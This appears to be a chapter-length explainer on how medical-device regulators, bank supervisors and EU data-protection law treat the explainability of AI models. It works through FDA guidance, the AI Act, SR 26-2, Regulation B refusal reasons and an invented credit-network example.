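Regulators can demand evidence that doctors and patients cannot obtain. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell software that reads X-rays. In the European Union, the manufacturer usually has to satisfy an independent assessment body. Both systems mainly require evidence that the software works in its intended use. Neither requires companies to provide pictures of a network's internals before selling the software, but both cover companies that choose to display them.

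The most detailed American text is the draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that the FDA published in January 2025. The agency has been slow to finish it, and put the final version on the lower-priority list in its plans for fiscal 2026. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said that final guidance was planned, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still unfinished in October 2026, when the agency made it a top priority for the next twelve months. Even the final version would only make recommendations, but the FDA drew them from its experience of reviewing such devices, so a company that ignores them should expect questions.

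### Performance studies planned in advance

Under the draft, a company should write its study protocol and analysis plan, including the sample size, subgroups and success criteria, before the validation study begins. It should also keep the test data away from the model's developers, who could otherwise adjust the model to fit those data. The FDA considers a single data collection site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

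The company should compare its performance goal with the limit of a confidence interval, not with the measured value alone. Suppose that the manufacturer of the invented chest-drain model sets a goal of 80% sensitivity. The model finds 860 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, so the 95% confidence interval is

0.86 ± 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000) ≈ 83.8% to 88.2%

The lower limit is above 80%, and the model passes. Yet it finds only half of the 200 patients who have no drain.

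This is why the FDA also asks for results by subgroup, including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, the hospital that supplied the data and the equipment that produced it. A chest drain fits best under the last, open-ended item on the list, "other relevant confounding factors", so someone at the company would have to think of it. A saliency map or a radiologist's review of the errors could help them do so. The subgroup could also be too small to show much, because the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in a subgroup unless the company makes a specific claim about it.

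The draft also covers how rejecting images can inflate a result. Many devices have a quality check that rejects poor images, which may be the difficult ones. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and a device rejects the X-rays of 100 and detects the condition in 810 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 90% on the X-rays it accepted, but 81% overall if it would have missed all 100 it rejected. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected images and calculating this worst case. For a chest X-ray model, the rejected images could easily include many bedside X-rays of very ill patients.

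The FDA also warns that a model may take a shortcut by learning to use a patient's demographic group, or something correlated with it, because one group had more disease in the training data. It writes that this is hard to detect in complex models whose variables people may not be able to understand. It concludes that the usefulness of an evaluation depends on the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data, and does not treat the problem as a reason to require explanations.

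### What the FDA wants to know about the network

The agency does ask about the inside of a model. A company should describe the model's architecture and parameters, the training method and the quantity that training minimised, in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model.

This information describes how the network was made and helps a reviewer spot likely weaknesses, such as a pre-trained component that learned from unsuitable data. But it doesn't explain any particular output, and the list doesn't include saliency maps or other pictures of what the network computes.

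### Heatmaps as part of the user interface

The FDA mentions heatmaps mainly when discussing what users see. It lists them, along with other overlays and quality indicators, among the elements that users may be able to switch on or off. A company should describe each of these elements, who can change it, and how it might affect users' decisions. The labelling should explain any visualisation that adds context to the model's output.

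The agency addresses the question most directly in an appendix on transparency. It writes that explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and raise users' confidence in its output, but that poorly designed or unvalidated ones could "significantly mislead users". It therefore says companies should develop and validate them "through appropriate testing".

The draft doesn't specify what testing is appropriate. At least two questions are relevant:

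- **Is the picture faithful?** Randomising the weights or blocking the highlighted patches can help to answer this. The passage on visualisations mentions neither.
- **Do users decide better with it?** The FDA wants visualisations validated for the target user group, and elsewhere it defines usability partly as whether users correctly understand, interpret and apply the information they get.

A heatmap can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the maps correctly highlighted bones, but clinicians still followed a biased model.

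The FDA says that the main evidence for tools that help clinicians read images is typically a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same kinds of image with and without the device. If the device comes with a heatmap, this study doesn't isolate the heatmap's effect either, because it measures the prediction and the heatmap together. Suppose that accuracy is 75% without the device and 82% with it. The prediction alone might have given 84%, in which case the heatmap lowered accuracy, or 78%, in which case it helped. Adding a third group that gets the prediction without the heatmap would show which is true, but would make the study larger.

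Some of the draft's arguments for transparency are weak because they count trust as a benefit even when the device doesn't deserve it. The FDA notes that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and that model cards (one- or two-page summaries of a model's purpose, performance and limits) can increase trust. But the agency also warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. By that standard, the manufacturer of the chest-drain model couldn't solve the model's problem by adding a line to the manual about patients without drains.

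The FDA and regulators in Britain and Canada take the same approach in their joint principles. The seventh principle of their *Good Machine Learning Practice* (2021), which the draft quotes, is to focus on the performance of the "Human-AI team" and not just of the model in isolation. Their later principles on transparency (2024) go slightly further towards explanation. Under these, manufacturers should communicate a model's logic, meaning how it reached a result, but only when that logic is available, so a manufacturer of an opaque network can follow them too.

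Generative models raise further questions because a model that drafts a radiology report can also write a fluent explanation of it. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to collect comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use these models, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Software whose advice a clinician can review

A second American text seems at first to demand explanations. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance issued in January, sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets four criteria:

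1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
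4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, software that analyses an X-ray, a tissue slide or a photograph of a mole for a medical purpose is a device, whatever it displays. This covers nearly every image model in the preceding sections, and a company can't avoid regulation by adding a heatmap, however good. The transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) gives two examples. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, provided that a professional reviews and finalises it. If the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains under the agency's oversight.

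The fourth criterion matters for models that work on ordinary health records. The FDA recommends giving the professional the following information:

| Topic | What the software or its labelling should provide |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended users and patients, and a use that isn't time-critical |
| Inputs | Which medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it must be |
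| General method | A plain-language summary, for example that the recommendations come from an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning |
| Data | Enough about the patients and sites for a doctor to judge whether they resemble the doctor's own patients |
| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including groups in which performance varied or nobody tested it |
| This patient | Relevant facts about the case, and any missing or unexpected values |

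A company could supply all of this without visualising a network's internals. Most of it is the kind of information about a model's performance and limits that the doctors interviewed in Toronto wanted. The FDA doesn't exclude machine learning from the exemption, and it applies the same standard to proprietary software.

The guidance comes closest to requiring an explanation of the individual result in one of its examples of software that fails. The program reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. It learned from 100,000 cases at 10 sites. The FDA gives three reasons why a doctor can't review the basis of the program's advice. The company doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, it doesn't say whether the development and validation data were independent or how the cases were distributed, and it provides nothing that would help a doctor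 understand the "key variables" behind the recommendations.

For a program that applies a guideline, a company can meet the third point by showing which of the patient's characteristics matched which rule. For a neural network, it would probably use a method like SHAP. Such methods don't require looking inside the network, but they are subject to the limits of attributions that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability to find out whether they meet the criterion, but it doesn't describe a test of whether the list of key variables is faithful.

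Software that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device and the FDA's device rules apply to it. Software that meets all four criteria is exempt from those rules, so the doctor's review partly replaces the regulator's, which is a lot to ask of the doctor. The FDA recognises that automation bias grows when there is little time, and therefore excludes software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis alarms, from the exemption. According to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the January revision moved this exclusion from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach, and did not specify when a decision counts as time-critical.

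Time pressure is only part of the problem, since the physicians in Prinster and colleagues' experiment mostly accepted wrong advice even without the pressure of a real ward. Doctors might do better with the validation results that the FDA recommends, but the experiments with clinicians described earlier didn't test this.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring that users can make sense of an output. Under Article 13, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and data requirements. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups of people only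 "when appropriate".

A doctor can interpret a network's output without understanding how the network computed it. For example, a doctor can interpret a score of 0.9 correctly by knowing that nine out of ten similar patients with that score had a collapsed lung. The wording allows a heatmap but does not seem to require one for every system. A manufacturer whose product has a heatmap would have to describe it in the instructions.

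Article 14 is about human oversight. The provider must build the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse its output
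- intervene or stop it

A hospital could have all of these in place and its doctors could still follow wrong advice, as many of Jabbour's participants did. Awareness of automation bias is also much harder to verify than a sensitivity figure. The FDA's reader studies have the advantage of measuring what users do with the device. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, since its separate law on medical devices already requires a clinical evaluation. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives some affected people a right to an explanation, which is more relevant to loan applicants.

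The duties in Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include most diagnostic software. An Annex III system on the market before its deadline will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

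Slow progress on technical standards contributed to the delay. Those standards will probably determine what manufacturers must do in practice to make an output interpretable, and whether they must test heatmaps. The amendment requires the European Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law. It also lets the Commission limit duties under the Act where product law already contains equivalent ones.

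### What companies disclose about authorised devices

Regulators see more evidence than hospitals do. For most authorised devices, the FDA publishes a summary of the information behind its decision. In the 2025 draft, it recommends that this summary include the class of model (such as a convolutional neural network), the model's limitations, the development and validation data, the patients' demographics and the uncertainty of the predictions. Companies may leave trade secrets out of the summary. The recommended contents don't include an explanation method or the results of testing one.

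Summaries from before the draft often contained much less. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) covers 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 of them described only retrospective studies, which use existing data. The summaries for 93 reported no evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. To show why testing at several sites matters, the researchers trained networks to detect collapsed lungs using data from one hospital. The networks did worse when tested at other hospitals.

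*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered a larger set of 692 devices and found similar results. Fewer than half of the summaries (46.1%) gave detailed results of performance studies, and only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients studied.

European documents are also hard to rely on. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products with European certification. The median product got 29.1% of the available points, and the best got 60.9%. The documents often lacked information about training data and the limits of safe use.

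If a public summary doesn't mention a test, the company may still have run it and shown the results only to the regulator, but a hospital can't use results it hasn't seen. The American counts cover clinical evidence and patients' characteristics, so they don't show how many authorised products display a heatmap or how many manufacturers have tested how it affects doctors' decisions. A hospital that wants to know this about a product has to ask the manufacturer, ideally before signing the contract.

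## What bank supervisors, lenders and loan applicants need

An American bank can usually start using a credit model without permission, whereas a company needs permission to sell software that reads X-rays. The bank validates the model itself, and supervisors may later examine how well it did so. They mainly want to know whether the model could cause losses or lead the bank to break the law. A refused applicant wants to know what counted against them, whether the bank had its facts right and what would change the decision.

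### SR 26-2 and the three parts of validation

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7 (2011), with SR 26-2. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it divides validation into three parts.

The first is conceptual soundness, which concerns the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. The second is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what actually happened. The third is ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still works when products, customers or markets change. All three need "effective challenge" from independent experts, and the guidance treats the rigour of their review as more important than where they sit in the organisation.

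The guidance covers explanations under conceptual soundness. According to the guidance, evaluating the underlying theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others. A bank could therefore use SHAP, or in principle a picture of a network's activations, as part of its evidence that the design makes sense. The guidance doesn't suggest that such evidence could replace outcomes analysis.

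Outcomes analysis needs no access to the inside of the model. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 5% of 10,000 new loans will default within a year, which would be 500 loans, and 650 default. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22

The excess of 150 is almost seven times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. (In a recession many borrowers default together, so the bank would also have to check whether the economy was to blame.)

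But outcomes analysis is limited in lending in a way that it usually isn't in medicine. A hospital can follow up the patients whom a model called healthy, while a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose the same bank refused 3,000 applicants with a predicted default rate of 20%, but only 8% would have defaulted. That is 240 defaults instead of the predicted 600, and the bank would have no repayment data to reveal the error.

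A bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, or find out how they repaid other lenders. An explanation might also help by showing, for example, that the model penalises people for making several credit enquiries. A validator might then wonder whether some of them were only comparing mortgage offers, but the bank would still need data on such people to find out how often the model was wrong about them. Explanations probably deserve somewhat more weight in credit than in radiology, though, because part of the direct evidence is always missing.

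The guidance also covers models that a bank buys. It recommends that the bank understand the model's design, development data and performance, although it acknowledges that the vendor may keep the code and methodology secret. In that case the bank can't visualise activations or gradients, but it can still compare the model's predictions with defaults among its own customers.

None of this is binding. SR 26-2 states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying with it, although they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure from the 2011 guidance, which examiners had long treated as if it were law. At the same time, the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

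### The gap for generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks through a series of actions. SR 26-2 covers an ordinary neural network that outputs a probability of default, but not a language model that reads an application and drafts a recommendation.

That gap could soon matter for lending. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), another law firm's summary, quotes the OCC as expecting that banks may consider using more generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". The OCC report also lists a lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods among the challenges.

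In April the OCC announced that the three agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The Daily Record (2026) still described it as a plan in June, and the request doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. It wouldn't impose any rules, since agencies use such requests to collect views before deciding whether to act.

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. ("Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for what American law calls artificial intelligence.) The OCC advises classifying a system by the possible consequences of its failure, its freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that helps staff draft internal documents.

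Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of several factors in this assessment, along with others such as whether a decision can be reversed. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it notes that their legal obligations stay the same even when an opaque system makes an outcome harder to explain. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications must therefore still tell refused applicants why they were refused.

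### Two other approaches

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, discusses what supervisors should do about models that nobody can fully explain. It distinguishes explainability (why a model produced an output) from interpretability (how the model's inner workings produced it). Other organisations use the two words the other way round, so a bank that promises its supervisor an "interpretable" model should define the term.

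According to the paper, existing guidelines require banks to examine a model more thoroughly if it is complex and important, so banks most need explanations for the models that are hardest to explain. The available tools don't solve this, because their explanations can be unfaithful or unstable and there is no accepted way to measure whether they are correct.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest that supervisors could sometimes accept a model that falls short of the explainability standard. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations.

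For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they propose a stricter output floor as one possible safeguard. The current floor, set by the international Basel III rules, stops a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. If the floor for opaque AI models were, say, 85%, it would have to use €85 billion. A stricter floor would limit the damage from an undetected error without requiring anyone to understand the network, but it wouldn't help an applicant whom the bank refused because of the same error.

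Models from outside suppliers are harder to validate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. The old American guidance allowed banks in this position to rely more on comparing the model with others and testing how its output responds to changed inputs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter. It says a bank must not consider such a model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it, which would probably rule out every large language model if taken literally.

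*Guideline E-23* from Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and includes AI in its definition of a model. The final text dates from September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management*. How explainable a model has to be depends on its purpose, its autonomy, the applicable rules and its possible effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers assess whether the model is conceptually sound, performs well and produces outputs that are explainable enough for the intended use. A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them.

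Institutions asked OSFI for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it throughout the final version of its guideline. But the guideline does not prescribe an explanation method or a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

| Text | Scope | Force | Role of explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Mainly American banks above $30 billion; excludes generative and agentic AI | Not enforceable | One option for assessing conceptual soundness |
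| OSFI | All federally regulated financial institutions in Canada; includes AI | The supervisor's expectations from May 2027 | A requirement that depends on how the bank uses the model |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Proposals for financial supervisors in general | None | A standard for each use, with limited waivers for models that perform much better |

Supervisors may also get their own tools. In August 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub started Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025), the project will prototype tools that explain the AI models banks use.

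### Why lenders mostly explain from outside

Credit data usually come as a table, with columns such as income, debts and missed payments. For such data, lenders have long used logistic regression, in which a weighted sum of the inputs gives the log odds of default, so one can read each input's contribution directly from its weight and value. Many newer models are tree ensembles, which add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees. These are too large to read, and they have no layers of activations to visualise. Lenders rarely publish their models, so it is hard to say exactly what share of lending decisions depends on each type.

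Banks also have little reason to switch to deep networks for this kind of data. In 2021 Björn Rafn Gunnarsson and colleagues compared deep networks with other methods on several credit data sets, and the deep networks did no better than the best tree ensembles (*Deep learning for credit scoring: Do or don't?*). This fits Rudin's argument that complex models often bring little benefit for tables of meaningful variables.

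Methods like SHAP work for all of these models, so a lender can keep the same procedure when it replaces one type with another. The most widely used explanation methods in the British survey were SHAP and feature importance, which ranks the inputs by how much they influence the model.

*Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (FinRegLab, 2023) describes the most relevant test of such methods on credit models. FinRegLab, an American non-profit, and the Stanford professors Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess applied open-source tools and tools from seven technology companies to a range of underwriting models. According to FinRegLab, lenders need such tools to identify what drives predictions for one applicant, for a group such as a minority, and for the model as a whole.

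*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness: Insights from Consumer Lending*, a workshop paper from the project, names three criteria for the tools: fidelity, consistency and usability. Fidelity means that an explanation accurately reflects the model. Consistency matters because an applicant shouldn't get different reasons depending on which software the lender uses.

FinRegLab concludes that the tools "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use. No tool was best at everything, so a lender would have to test its chosen tool on its own model. FinRegLab's findings are more favourable than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems might suggest, but the two are compatible because the theorems concern what an attribution guarantees for every possible model.

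The workshop paper focuses on usability for fair lending, where a lender looks for a model that predicts about as well as its current one but disadvantages a protected group less. A common measure of disadvantage is the ratio of the groups' approval rates. If a model approves 45% of minority applicants and 60% of others, the ratio is 45/60 = 0.75. If a second model with nearly the same accuracy approves 48% and 59%, its ratio is 0.81, and the lender should consider switching.

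An explanation can identify an input that contributes to the gap in approval rates, but removing that input may not help much, because the model can often reconstruct it from others. To find out, the lender has to build the alternative model and measure its accuracy and approval rates. Visualising the network's inside would have the same limitation. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the law against credit discrimination, generally bars lenders from asking about race, except for certain loans such as mortgages. Without those answers, lenders lack reliable labels for training a probe or comparing approval rates.

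### Looking inside a language model at a lender

Research on network internals in finance is scarce. In 2024 Ashkan Golgoon, Khashayar Filom and Arjun Ravi Kannan, who worked at the American lender Discover, published one of the first studies. They gave prompts about possible violations of fair-lending law to the model GPT-2 small and looked for the components that determined its answers.

They focused on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. First they calculated how much each head contributed directly to the model's preference for one answer over the other. Then they ran the model on an original prompt and an altered one, copied activations from one run into the other, and recorded whether the answer changed. Three heads in the last two layers pushed the model towards the right answer, and two others pushed against it.

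An intervention like this is better evidence of what the model relies on than a picture of active heads. But it locates only part of a computation in a small, old model, and the task was to monitor compliance, not to decide who gets a loan. A bank would still have to count the violations the model misses. Mahale's results for the same model, though on a different task, also suggest that another competent analyst could have found different components.

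Larger models are even harder to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic have used to trace some of the steps between a prompt and Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer. A language model can also write out its reasoning, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an appealing explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion. A lender that pasted such text into refusal letters would risk giving applicants false reasons.

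### Specific reasons under American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. After a refusal, the lender must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation adds several details:

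- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender must name a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious.
- The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

The first of these in effect requires explanations to be faithful, which many rules on explanations do not. The last one lets a lender comply by giving a short list of words, which may not tell the applicant what to change.

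The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that these duties also apply to complex algorithms, and that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too opaque to explain. In a second circular in 2023, it added that lenders can't tick the closest item on the regulation's sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew its circulars.

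### An invented refusal

The following bank, network and applicants are invented. The network has three inputs: the number of payments an applicant missed in the past year (m), the applicant's debts in tenths of annual income (d), and years in the current job (t). It has two units in its hidden layer:

unit 1 = max(0, m + d − 3)

unit 2 = max(0, 5 − t)

risk score = 2 × unit 1 + unit 2

The bank refuses anyone with a score above 6. Anna and Ben both apply. The last row shows the average for recent applicants whom the bank only just accepted.

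| | Missed payments, m | Debts, d | Years in job, t | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Just accepted | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A map of the activations is identical for Anna and Ben, with a bright first unit and a dim second one. The map is accurate, but the bank can't use it to write either letter, because the two applicants need different explanations. Ben has never missed a payment, and Anna has no more debt than the people the bank just accepted.

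A gradient map doesn't separate them either. For both applicants, the score rises by 2 with each additional missed payment or additional tenth of income in debt, and falls by 1 with each additional year in the job. Naming the feature would help the bank a little. A sparse autoencoder might produce the label "financial strain" for unit 1, but that covers both missed payments and heavy debts, and the bank has to state in a refusal letter which of them led to the refusal.

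To find the reasons, the bank has to compare each applicant's inputs with someone else's. Anna has two more missed payments than the applicants just above the line, which adds 2 × 2 = 4 points and accounts for the whole difference between her score of 9 and their 5. Ben's debts are higher than theirs by three tenths of income, which adds 6 points, and his clean payment record takes off 2. The main reason is missed payments for Anna and excessive debt for Ben. The bank could have worked this out without opening the network, by changing one input at a time and recording the score.

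A real network has many more units, and their activations would probably differ between Anna and Ben. But someone would have to trace each difference back to the inputs before it could appear in a letter.

The calculation also depends on the comparison group. Regulation B's commentary allows a lender to compare an applicant either with those at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants. Suppose this bank attracts people in financial difficulty, and its average applicant has missed three payments, has debts of three tenths of income and has been in the same job for four years. Compared with that person, Anna's missed payments add nothing, and her slightly higher debts add 2 points. The main reason in her letter would change from missed payments to debt, although neither her application nor the network had changed. Both reasons would be true relative to their comparison group,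 but Anna normally couldn't tell from her letter which group the bank had used.

A correct reason also lets an applicant find errors. If Anna has in fact missed only one payment, she will know what to dispute when the letter gives missed payments as the reason. When a lender bases a refusal on a credit report, American law requires it to tell her which agency supplied the report, and gives her the right to a free copy and to challenge mistakes.

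### Whether consumers can use an explanation

*Credit where credit is due*, a 2025 research note from the FCA, reports an online experiment on explanations of credit decisions. Participants judged algorithm-assisted decisions, some of which contained errors. The type of explanation affected how well participants judged them, but the effect varied with the type of error in ways the researchers had not expected.

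That finding complicates any attempt to set a standard format for refusal letters. A list of the data that the lender used may help someone notice a wrong income figure without helping them notice that the algorithm treated a correct figure unreasonably. As in the experiments with doctors, asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't show whether it works. A lender could plant known errors in sample letters and count how many people find them, which would be much cheaper than a clinical trial. People in an online experiment don't need the loan, though, so real applicants may read their letters more carefully or be too discouraged to challenge them.

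### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law deals with refusals through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

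The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

The Court decided that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation meets that standard. The Court said it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

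By this reasoning, even a complete and faithful map of a network's activations would fail for much the same reason as a formula. The Court suggests a counterfactual explanation instead. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a person who earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

Anna's and Ben's bank could easily produce such statements. Ben would have got the loan with debts of 55% of his annual income instead of 70%. Anna would have got it with one missed payment instead of three. But she would also have got it with three missed payments and debts of 25% of her income instead of 40%:

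2 × (3 + 2.5 − 3) + 1 = 6

She can't undo a missed payment, so the second statement is more useful to her, although missed payments are the main reason under the first American method. A good letter would include both the principal reason and a practical way to get accepted. The bank should add that the second statement holds only for its current model, because it may have retrained that model by the time she has paid off the debt.

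Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but the Court didn't accept this as a general reason to refuse one. A company that claims the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The detailed workings of a model can therefore still matter in a dispute, but an authority or a judge examines them, probably with expert help.

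### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but the main duties for such systems apply only from December 2027.

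The wording is more about the decision than the model. If a loan officer saw Ben's score of 9 and refused him, the bank would have to say what part the score played, whether the officer could have overruled it, and what other factors counted, none of which could be computed from the network.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little for consumer loans. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation when a lender uses automated processing of their data to assess their creditworthiness. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. For Anna, whose two missing payments may be a clerical error, a review by someone who can correct the record would probably help more than a better explanation.
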